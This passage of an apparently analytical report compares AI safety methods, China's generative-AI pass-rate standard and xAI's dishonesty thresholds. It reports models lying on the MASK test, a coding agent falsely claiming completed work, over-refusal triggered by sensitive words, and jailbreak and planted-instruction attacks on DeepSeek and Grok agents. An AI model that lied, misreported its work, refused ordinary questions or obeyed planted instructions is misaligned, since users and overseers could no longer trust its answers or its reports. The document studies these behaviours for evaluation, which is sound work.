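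These results are hard to compare with O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 300 million tokens. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with factual questions. The models also differed in size.

Removing individual words and phrases from training data may work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford removed medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. Models with the finer filtering also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, which is evidence against the worry that a model cannot learn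 to refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about.

Filtering has two limits. O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, and a search tool could supply it the same way. Filtering also seems to suit knowledge better than behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it more effective for broad fields than for narrow behaviors. Abusive output, for example, doesn't depend on rare facts, so removing a few documents won't prevent it. The report adds that errors and damage to data quality make large collections difficult to filter.

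A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, and forbade only answers that named a drug that would cause a given harm. They removed all such answers from the training data, but fine-tuning still brought the forbidden behavior back in 43 percent of attempts. Removing every mention of harmful effects reduced that rate almost to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73 to 54 percent.

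Their alternative keeps the text and adds safety labels to it. A small classifier labels each passage of up to about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and the label goes into the training text right after the passage. Each unsafe label is followed by a marker that ends the text. The model learns to label its own output as it writes and to stop after an unsafe label. By the usual rule of thumb, labelling every passage would take at least 12 percent as much computing as training their main model did, though the share would be much smaller for a large model.

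After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model using this method gave unsafe answers to 7 percent of harmful requests, compared with more than 75 percent for the other two models. But that result depends on the provider controlling the fine-tuning and mixing in some safety examples. Without the provider's countermeasures, the rate rose to 79.5 percent, so the method offers little protection for a model that anyone can download.

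### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, is a commercial example. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. It is an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), so Moonshot could not rely on filters. Tests of raw ability also leave out filters. NIST, the US standards institute, published a comparison of K3 with closed American models at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), for which the testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards.

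Moonshot noticed that the new model got steadily better at hacking during this later training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data it added after the original pretraining, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

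Moonshot tested the effect by giving the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and asking for working exploits. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3 percent for K3 and 85.7 percent for a rival open model from DeepSeek. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. The effect may have been modest because the cuts came after the original pretraining, so the model kept whatever K3 had already learned.

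This made Moonshot's model worse at hacking, an ability that security teams also want. It is unclear whether the model also got worse at ordinary coding, because the published comparison covers only hacking. The released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.

No outcome threshold seems to have forced Moonshot to curb the hacking ability of its new Kimi model. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier, which may also have influenced the decision.

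### Combining methods

Combining safety methods helps if they fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that the probe and classifier together beat either one alone. O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining data filtering with circuit breaking, because circuit breaking covered the case where the user supplies the information. But none of their combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

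Wrongful refusals add up across layers. If two filters each refuse 1 percent of harmless questions and their errors are unrelated, the pair refuses about 2 percent. Anthropic's newer system avoids much of this increase because the probe can only send an exchange for a closer look, not refuse it. *Beyond the Prompt* similarly combines a score for the question and a score for the answer into one decision. With this method, refusals on XSTest rose only from 12.2 to 15.6 percent.

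### Whether robust methods cost more

Some robust methods are inexpensive. Anthropic's newer filter costs far less than the old one and appears to be at least as robust. Data filtering held up best against fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' tests and used less than 1 percent of the training compute. An instruction in the system prompt is nearly free to run, but it can make the model refuse more legitimate users than either kind of filtering does.

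Data filtering is cheap for a developer that is about to train a new model. A developer with a finished model and a test next month would have to pretrain again, at over a hundred times the cost of the filtering. Announcing a rule well in advance therefore leaves developers with more options they can afford.

The number of users matters too, because a classifier filter uses computing on every question, while data filtering uses it only once. If a company uses as much computing to answer questions as to train the model, Anthropic's first filter, which adds 23 percent to the computing for answers, would use about 28 times as much as O'Brien and colleagues' data filtering. If the newer system needs 3.5 percent as much computing as the first filter, it would use about the same amount as the data filtering.

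These figures leave out the cost of development, which is probably where robust methods are most expensive. Developing Anthropic's probe included designing it and organising 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system alone. A large company can spread this cost over many customers and models, but a small one can't. The order of costs in the invented example therefore fits a small developer with a finished model fairly well. For a large developer planning its next model, data filtering could be cheaper than a good filter.

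The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a developer that already has a finished model.

| Method | Cost | Speed to add | Protection outside the test | Survives release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | Almost no computing; 8 to 31 points more wrongful refusals on sensitive-sounding questions | Hours | Weak, and varies by model | No |
| Keyword filter | Almost no computing; catches harmless uses of listed words | Hours to days | Weak against rewording | No |
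| Classifier filter | 23% more computing in 2025, much less in 2026 | Days if ready-made, months if custom | Strong in the best systems, though experts can get through | No |
| Safety training | Data, computing and retesting | Days to weeks | Good on direct requests, weak under attack | Partly; a little fine-tuning undoes it |
| Training against attacks | As above, plus a supply of attacks | Weeks | Better on familiar kinds of attack | Partly; even harmless fine-tuning can undo it |
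| Data filtering | Under 1% of training computing before pretraining; otherwise a new training run | Months | Strong for knowledge, weak for behavior and for information in the prompt | Largely, but enough fine-tuning can restore the knowledge |
| Safety labels in the pretraining text | Labelling all the text, plus a new training run | Months | Strong in tests on small models | No, if attackers control the fine-tuning |
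| Layers | The sum of the parts, or less if a cheap layer screens for a dear one | As slow as the slowest layer | Usually better than one method alone | Only the layers inside the model |

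## China's pass rates for generative AI and how developers meet them

Chinese chatbot developers choose among these methods with official pass rates in mind. The rates come from GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard cited at the start. The Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard mainly serves to control political content, so it is a slightly awkward example for readers interested in dangerous capabilities. But few other rules set numerical thresholds for generative AI, and outside researchers have examined several of the services subject to this one.

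### What the standard requires

The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The May 2024 draft of the national standard largely repeated that document, according to Bit Wise's explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. But the draft dropped a passage telling developers to watch for long-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons. TC260-003 had given no details on how to do this.

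The final version lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", including subversion and separatism but also terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

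There are three pass rates:

| What the test counts | Pass rate | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Topics the bank must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | 2,000 | 1,000 | All 31 risks |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | 500 | 300 | The 17 political and discrimination risks |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | 500 | 300 | China's political system, history and culture, plus topics such as gender and health |

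Developers have to update all three banks at least once a month. For the 90 percent rate, people grade one sample of 1,000 answers and software grades another. The standard's main text gives only this rate. It also requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but the two refusal rates and all the bank and sample sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference".

The requirements emphasise political risks. The largest question bank must include at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 for each of the others. The refusal bank and the developer's list of at least 10,000 keywords have to cover only those same 17 political and discrimination risks. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, describes the 2024 draft as primarily about content the Communist Party finds objectionable.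 The final list of risks includes terrorism and violence, but no item deals specifically with chemical weapons, malware or a model that deceives its user.

Individual risks don't have their own pass rates, so if a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on each political risk, a model could fail every question on three of those risks and still pass. An official would probably not overlook a chatbot that got every question about subversion wrong, but the chatbot could still meet the required pass rate.

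Most of the standard consists of design and process rules rather than outcome thresholds. Developers must sample each source of training data, reject any source with more than 5 percent illegal or harmful content, and filter everything else before use. They must screen users' questions with keywords, classifiers or other means, suspend users who keep entering forbidden material, and employ enough people to monitor the service. A developer that relied on safety training alone would therefore break the standard even if its model scored 100 percent.

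### Registration and the official tests

GB/T 45654-2025 is formally voluntary, since the "T" marks a recommended standard, but it supports a registration process that developers must complete before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. When they apply, they submit their data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), had accepted 1,245 services by the end of October 2026, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications built on models that had already gone through the process. The notice doesn't give the number of failures, so it doesn't show how hard the process is.

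The authorities also run their own tests before launch, so meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient, according to Bit Wise. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that CAC officials would test models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies with questions about political topics and President Xi Jinping. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who described such a visit. Officials did the audit in the company's conference room, and the company failed without learning exactly why. It passed the second time, after talking to its peers and "a bit of guessing and adjusting".

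The officials' questions work somewhat like a held-out test, but companies that fail can ask companies that passed, so some of the content presumably leaks. Secrecy also leaves developers unsure how much they must do to pass, which may lead them to make their models refuse more than the rules require.

NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, has advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent and to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. It told customers that provincial offices of the CAC often demand higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase benefits if developers believe this, and one of its subsidiaries helped draft the final standard. The advice is sensible anyway, because a developer needs a refusal rate of roughly 97 percent to be fairly sure of scoring 95 percent on 300 questions. If provincial offices do ask for more, the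 score developers need varies by province, and scores might not cluster just above 95 percent even if every developer does the minimum.

### Who writes the questions

Developers write their own question banks. The standard sets the topics and the minimum number of questions but not their difficulty, so a developer could write 50 easy questions about each risk. Developers can hire an outside agency to run the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that essentially none had. The developers Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were also among the organisations that drafted the standard.

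The pass rates don't depend on red-teaming, so a model has to refuse plainly worded questions, but nobody has to test whether it would refuse disguised versions of them. The main restraint on developers using easy questions is that the authorities receive the question bank and can compare it with their own.

That may change. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities started building a state safety benchmark in July 2026. It is meant to address risks including data leaks and false statements. Developers could still train on the questions if the state published them.

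Clause 5.1 of the standard suggests, as one possible safety measure, that a developer collect questions that make its model produce risky answers, use them to optimise the model, and then test again. Fixing known failures this way is worthwhile and normal engineering practice. But the clause does not ask for new questions in the second test, nor does it require the developer to keep this collection separate from the question banks used to measure pass rates. A developer that followed the suggestion literally could end up measuring how well its model had memorised the corrections. The monthly updates to the banks reduce this problem if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

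### Where the test reads the answer

The same clause defines "model-generated content" as original content that comes directly from the model, with no other processing. The 90 percent rate applies to this content, so on a plain reading an output filter does not count towards it. An input filter shouldn't help either, since a blocked question produces no model output to grade.

The wording on refusals is less clear. It refers to "the model's refusal rate" and doesn't use the defined term. For a copyright check, the drafters tell the tester to enter questions through the service's interface. They don't say this for refusals, which suggests that they meant the model alone. If so, a keyword list can't meet the 95 percent rate as written, although it might satisfy an official who tests the finished service.

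Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers follow the definition, because developers run the tests privately. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and nine had one by the day of launch. Most of what outsiders know about developers' methods therefore comes from probing the services.

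### What five services blocked

The most detailed testing is in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked five popular services each of the 240 versions five times between 9 and 16 March 2025.

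Researchers recorded the traffic between each service and the browser, so they could often tell whether a refusal came from a separate filter and at what stage the filter acted. All five services blocked some questions before the model answered and some answers after the model started writing. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked after a web search returned results.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common kind of block |
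|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Input (89%) |

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. Three of those services blocked the same questions in both forms of Chinese but a largely different set in English, which is consistent with separate keyword lists for the two languages. Output blocking was much less consistent, and only about one in twelve of the questions that triggered it did so in every run. A model words its answer differently each time, so an output filter may block one answer to a question and allow another.

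The output blocks are more informative because they show what the model would have answered without the filter. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers were on average nearly as long as normal ones, so the models had evidently not refused. The raw models might still pass the 90 percent test, because Ablove and colleagues chose their questions to provoke censorship and some blocked answers were harmless. When asked who leads China, Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping, but the filter replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. The standard limits refusals on topics that include China's political system, so a crude filter could make a service fail if the test were scored on what users see.

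Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao under the same rules. Doubao's developer may have trained its model more thoroughly, so that the filter rarely had to block a question, or it may have tolerated more. The study covers only visible blocking, not refusals or evasive answers that the model learned in training, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Wall Street Journal article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. The researchers concluded that some of it was in the models but much of it took place later, which is consistent with the evidence from output blocks. The finding seems hard to reconcile with a pass rate measured on raw output. Perhaps a model can reach 90 percent and still answer many of the questions that interest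 foreign researchers, or perhaps developers ran the official test with their filters on.

### What developers asked for and paid for

In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked the authorities not to control training data too tightly, to leave room for technological development, and to focus restrictions more on output. It made exceptions for national security, personal information and trade secrets. An Alibaba white paper from the same year called control over users' inputs one of the most effective measures.

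This is what we would expect from the cost comparison, especially since good Chinese training data was already hard to get. But the article was an attempt to influence policy, so it is evidence of what Alibaba wanted the rules to be, not of how it complied with them. Alibaba's suggestion also doesn't necessarily imply filters, since safety training can also restrict output.

Some developers pay agencies to help their chatbots pass the official exam. According to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, the Wall Street Journal found a "cottage industry" of these agencies, which work like test-preparation services. An agency that supplies thousands of varied questions and good refusals might improve a small company's model more than the company could by itself, whereas one that sells remembered exam questions would do little besides raise the score. It is unclear from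 Telecomlive's summary which of these the agencies mostly do.

### How the models behave under altered prompts

If Chinese developers had made their models only compliant enough to pass, the models should do badly on reworded test questions. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available check. The team, from Tongji University in Shanghai, tested 20 models, nine of them Chinese, on 2,303 Chinese-language questions. Three AI models graded each answer for compliance with the Chinese rules and recorded whether it was a refusal. On 249 questions that legal experts also graded, the AI grades matched the experts' majority 98.8 percent of the time.

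On the original questions, some foreign models did about as well as Chinese ones. Claude 4.5 complied on 98.3 percent, Alibaba's Qwen3 on 98.0, Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 96.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 95.7. Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold, though their developers were not subject to a Chinese pass rate. The Chinese models' advantage was largest on socialist values and the constitution, and smallest on commercial matters.

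Cui and colleagues then altered the prompts in two steps, first giving the model a hostile persona and then also ordering it not to refuse. These are the average results, in percent:

| | Original questions | Persona | Persona and order not to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, compliance | 97.0 | 98.8 | 90.6 |
| Chinese models, refusal | 80.3 | 98.0 | 90.6 |
| Other models, compliance | 88.6 | 75.4 | 61.4 |
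| Other models, refusal | 88.8 | 88.2 | 76.6 |

Compliance fell by about 6 points for the Chinese models and 27 for the others. The smaller drop is evidence that China's required pass rates produced more than surface compliance, because a model that had only memorised refusals to plain questions would probably have done worse.

The refusal rates make the result less impressive. With the altered prompts, the Chinese models' compliance and refusal rates are almost identical, which suggests that nearly every acceptable answer was a refusal. The persona text also openly attacks socialism and the Chinese content rules. A model that reacts to sensitive words would refuse any question because of the persona alone, and the jump in refusals from 80 to 98 percent fits that explanation. Such caution would leave ordinary users with unanswered questions.

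The test was also not held out, because 2,100 of its 2,303 questions come from a collection that Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute published in 2024. Both bodies helped draft the standard, so developers had good reason to practise on these questions. Cui and colleagues also don't report whether they questioned the models alone or through services with filters.

Cui and colleagues also don't list the models behind the averages in the table. The Chinese average of 97.0 percent can't cover all nine Chinese models on the full set of questions. Five of the nine averaged only 89.2 percent on that set, so the other four would have had to average above 100 percent. They either tested the altered prompts on a stronger group of Chinese models or used different questions for this part. The gap between Chinese and foreign models on altered prompts may therefore be smaller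 than it looks.

In a separate experiment, ten models received the text of the Chinese constitution and were graded on how well they applied it to a situation. A bare refusal earned no credit. Qwen3 scored 99 percent, GLM-4.7 (from the Chinese company Z.AI) scored 100 and Kimi K2 scored 94, so the better Chinese models can do more than refuse. But GPT-5.1 also scored 100 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98. The skill seems to come with general capability, and China's pass rates aren't needed to explain it.

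### Harms the standard does not list

However, a DeepSeek model did much worse than American models on dangerous requests of the kind that worry Western governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 (versions that carry out tasks with software tools) were also 12 times as likely, on average, as the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

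Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave Woo a similar assessment. Recent tests had found Chinese chatbots easier to jailbreak than American ones when users wrote in English. But researchers outside China told Woo that Chinese chatbots were often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. The standard lists violence, pornography and danger to people's health, so this is roughly what one would expect if developers concentrate on the harms listed in the rules.

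Several factors limit what can be concluded from this contrast. CAISI tested different models than Cui and colleagues did, with different jailbreaks, and R1-0528 came out before the final standard took effect. DeepSeek is also much smaller than the American companies and might have spent less on resistance to jailbreaks under any rules. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in how American and Chinese products compare, although the choice of questions alone can't explain a gap of 94 to 8. NIST's later comparison of Kimi K3 with American models measured hacking ability, not willingness to help, so it can't be used to tell whether the gap in refusals has closed.

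Chinese developers evidently also do some safety work that doesn't help them meet the pass rates. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, although the standard has no item on cyberattacks.

### How much of this the pass rates caused

The heavy use of filters in March 2025 may reflect developers choosing the cheapest way to comply. The timing doesn't rule this out, because although the final standard took effect almost eight months after Ablove and colleagues collected their data, TC260-003 contained much the same requirements and was already a year old in March 2025.

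A bigger problem is that the rules require input screening, and the 2024 draft already required providers to monitor what users typed. When Qwen or Doubao blocks a question on arrival, its developer is at least partly complying with a rule that prescribes the method. The blocking is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would choose if a rule set only a threshold.

Output filters are a better test of whether the pass rates drive developers' choices, and they suggest that other pressures matter more. The final standard explicitly requires keyword checks on output only for models that run on the user's own device. An output filter doesn't help an online service reach the 90 percent rate if developers test answers at the point the standard specifies. Companies use these filters anyway, probably because they are responsible for whatever appears on a user's screen. In the earlier model,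 *λ* is high for political content, since the authorities can shut a service down over it. Ablove and colleagues mention two sites that the authorities reportedly ordered to stop offering generative AI in July 2023 because they had not met the legal requirements.

Filters also took unusually little extra work for Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, which had spent years building keyword lists and review teams for their search engines and social networks before they had chatbots. A Western developer facing the same threshold would start without those lists and teams and might choose a different method.

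Enforcement has continued in the same direction. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by September 2026. Beijing's regulators told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material. The CAC reported that Doubao, Qwen and two other large chatbot services had tightened their review of training and output content. Anyone repeating the March 2025 study now would struggle to separate the effect of the November 2025 standard from that of the campaign.

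A more convincing study would compare the raw output of the same companies' models from before and after November 2025, on both listed and unlisted harms. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders could run this comparison without permission. Nobody seems to have done it yet.

### What police inspectors found

During 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security inspected models and services that had already completed registration. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 summarises the bureau's conclusions, published on 6 December, in *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau found that most operators still concentrated their protective resources on getting the model to "say fewer wrong things" and had no verifiable control over what happened to outputs and data afterwards. It wrote that registration is a condition of entry and not proof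 of safety, and it complained of companies that bought security equipment and left it unused.

*China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the companies police inspected had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data. The police bureau did not disclose how many companies it inspected. Over 200 services also failed to meet China's general cybersecurity scheme.

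This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, that effort goes to the task the test measures, but the evidence is only suggestive. The bureau is responsible for data and network security, so it was likely to look for faults there, and it published no comparable figures from before the standard. Some of the training-data problems may be missing paperwork rather than unfiltered text. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements to trace data to its source were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it. China's standard already prescribes data filtering, the method that best withstood fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but an inspector can't tell from a chatbot's refusal rate whether the developer filtered the data.

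## Thresholds AI companies set for themselves

Chinese developers work to an official threshold, but some companies set their own. These companies also pick the test, run it and decide what happens when a model fails. The best-documented example is xAI, now also trading as SpaceXAI. It published two numerical thresholds in August 2025 and has since released results for seven models, from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, so outsiders can track what happened to the thresholds.

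### What xAI promised

xAI (2025) announced both thresholds in its *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August 2025, as conditions for releasing a system. One concerns weapons. With SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, xAI had written a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its systems had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The other concerns loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Here a model had to lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK. xAI set no threshold for hacking, although it planned to add more.

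xAI's framework left the choice of safety method open, listing safety training, instructions in the system prompt, and filters on questions and answers as options. It also said xAI could release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks identified by a particular benchmark. xAI gave the fairly harmless example of providing a model that is good at hacking to trusted parties who would use it for defence.

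Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted in July that Grok 4 was already on sale without the usual safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed a month later and has the same date as the framework. xAI therefore presumably knew that its best model lied 43 percent of the time when it published a limit of 50 percent, which makes the threshold for lying look less arbitrary, though not more demanding.

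### How MASK works

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has 1,000 questions, and the tester goes through three steps for each:

1. Put the model in a situation where lying is to its advantage, and record its answer.
2. Ask about the same matter in a separate, neutral conversation to find out what the model believes.
3. Check whether the answer contradicts the belief.

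For example, the tester might ask a model playing a company's press officer whether a product is safe, then ask again without the role. The second question tests what the model believes, which lets the tester distinguish a lie from a mistake. A model that wrongly believes the product is safe, and says so both times, hasn't lied.

The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers on topics where the model's beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 80 percent of the questions and lies on 60 percent of those. Its dishonesty rate is 48 percent, so it would meet xAI's threshold even though it lies on most of the questions where it has consistent beliefs. A developer could lower the rate by making the model more honest or by making it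 evade more questions.

### The scores from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

These are the results from xAI's model cards, the safety reports it publishes for each model:

| Model and date of card | Dishonesty rate | Test | What xAI thought affected the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | MASK | An honesty instruction in the system prompt |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK | Safety training may have raised it |
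| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK | An honesty instruction, when added, cut it to 21% and 54% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK | Honesty training |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% | "Modified version" of MASK | Possibly better instruction-following |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | No specific cause given |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | No specific cause given |

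Input filters don't appear in the last column because xAI uses them against questions about weapons and other serious harms, not against lying.

In 2025, the four scores that met the threshold were all between 43 and 49 percent. A pass/fail rule would be expected to produce similar clustering, but four scores are few, and xAI also released two configurations well over the limit, so the threshold can't have influenced the scores much. The closest result, 49 percent for Grok 4.1, doesn't establish that the model lies less than half the time, because the margin of error with 1,000 questions is about three points either way.

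xAI's explanations are also hard to check. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), training the model to be honest reduced its lying, yet Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4. Both things can be true if the new model would otherwise have been much worse, but xAI didn't publish a score without the honesty training. Sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's mistaken opinion, rose from 7 percent to 19 percent with reasoning and 23 percent without. The framework names sycophancy alongside deception as a possible warning sign for loss of control, but sets no limit on it.

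### The release of Grok Code Fast 1

xAI exceeded its own threshold within a week. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework, and reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI gave two reasons for thinking the model safe enough. It was less capable than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking. It was also meant for writing code, and xAI didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so the MASK result did "not currently pose serious concerns".

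*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its rule, and reasonably asks what analysis of loss of control would make an exception for coding agents, which can edit files and run commands and so have more opportunity to do damage than chatbots. xAI's best defence is that it ran MASK on the bare model, without the software that turns it into a coding agent, so the score is weak evidence about how it behaves as a coding agent. The result on AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can divert an agent from its task, was arguably more relevant. Attacks succeeded 26.9 percent of the time, up from 2 percent for Grok 4, but xAI had no threshold for this test.

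In the same card, xAI suggested that its safety training partly caused the lying, because that training teaches the model to answer everything except requests with a clear intent to do something prohibited. The model answered almost none of the requests on xAI's general refusal test. If xAI is right, the training that produced this strong refusal score also worsened the honesty score.

### One line in the system prompt

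xAI's early choices fit the prediction that developers start with cheap methods. For Grok 4, its main protection against lying was an instruction in the system prompt. The Grok Code Fast 1 card describes a fixed passage of text that reminds the model of the safety policy, and one of the benefits xAI lists is that it "reduces the amount of training required". Developers seldom state the trade-off so openly.

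xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) shows how much such text can do. xAI tried adding a few sentences telling the model to answer factual questions truthfully and, if asked for false information, to remind the user of the truth. With reasoning on, the dishonesty rate fell from 47 to 21 percent. With reasoning off it fell only from 63 to 54, still over the limit.

It is unclear whether customers got this protection. xAI wrote in one passage that it had implemented an honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast, as it had promised in its framework, but in another that the deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception. If the second passage is correct, xAI left out a measure that took almost no effort and halved the lying in a mode that already met the threshold. We would expect this of a company aiming only to pass, but other explanations are possible. For example, some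 customers want a model that will write fiction or play a part, and xAI did advise those who needed truthful answers to add the instruction themselves.

Relying on instructions also has a drawback that MASK doesn't measure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that the model became more honest because it followed instructions better, and gives the same reason for a new weakness. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 percent of test scenarios, up from 16 percent for Grok 4. Attacks in AgentDojo tests succeeded 33 percent of the time. xAI did not report an honesty score for the model's multi-agent mode, in which several copies work together, because MASK replaces the system prompts those copies depend on.

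### How the threshold disappeared

In December xAI (2025) repeated both thresholds word for word in a new framework. xAI (2026) dropped them from the version that took effect on 30 June. That document refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures for them and doesn't mention MASK. The decision to release a model now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were.

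The test changed at about the same time. Grok 4.20's score came from a modified version of MASK, though xAI compared it with Grok 4's 43 percent on the original. MASK-Rectified seems to have first appeared in July 2026, in xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5. It doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. Grok 4.5's dishonesty rate on this test was 0.67 percent, which xAI described as a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result.

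The change is defensible, because a test that assigns models a role and then counts what they say in that role as lying partly measures obedience. But in real use, much of the pressure to lie also comes from an assigned role, such as a sales assistant whose employer wants to hide a defect. With MASK-Rectified, xAI decides when role-play is obvious. Since xAI hasn't published both scores for the same model, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 27 percent to 0.67 percent came from a more honest model and how much from the new scoring.

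Another result in the same card is a reason for caution. FalseClaimBench, an internal xAI test, checks whether a coding agent claims to have done work it never did. Only 84 percent of Grok 4.5's reports were fully true. The two rival models xAI tested did much worse, and some of the false reports may be honest errors, but the remaining 16 percent is still far above 0.67 percent.

Customers could use the model before xAI published any of these numbers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, and the model card is dated 14 July. xAI later revised its account of some tests. According to an earlier version, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company ran a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge with its safeguards on. The revised card reports identical scores with the safeguards off.

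xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 gives a MASK-Rectified rate of 1.90 percent, nearly three times that of Grok 4.5, after a correction five days after the card's original date. xAI also wrote there that the model was below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, which is impossible to verify against a framework without figures. There is already a newer model, Grok 4.7, in Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*.

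### The threshold for restricted questions

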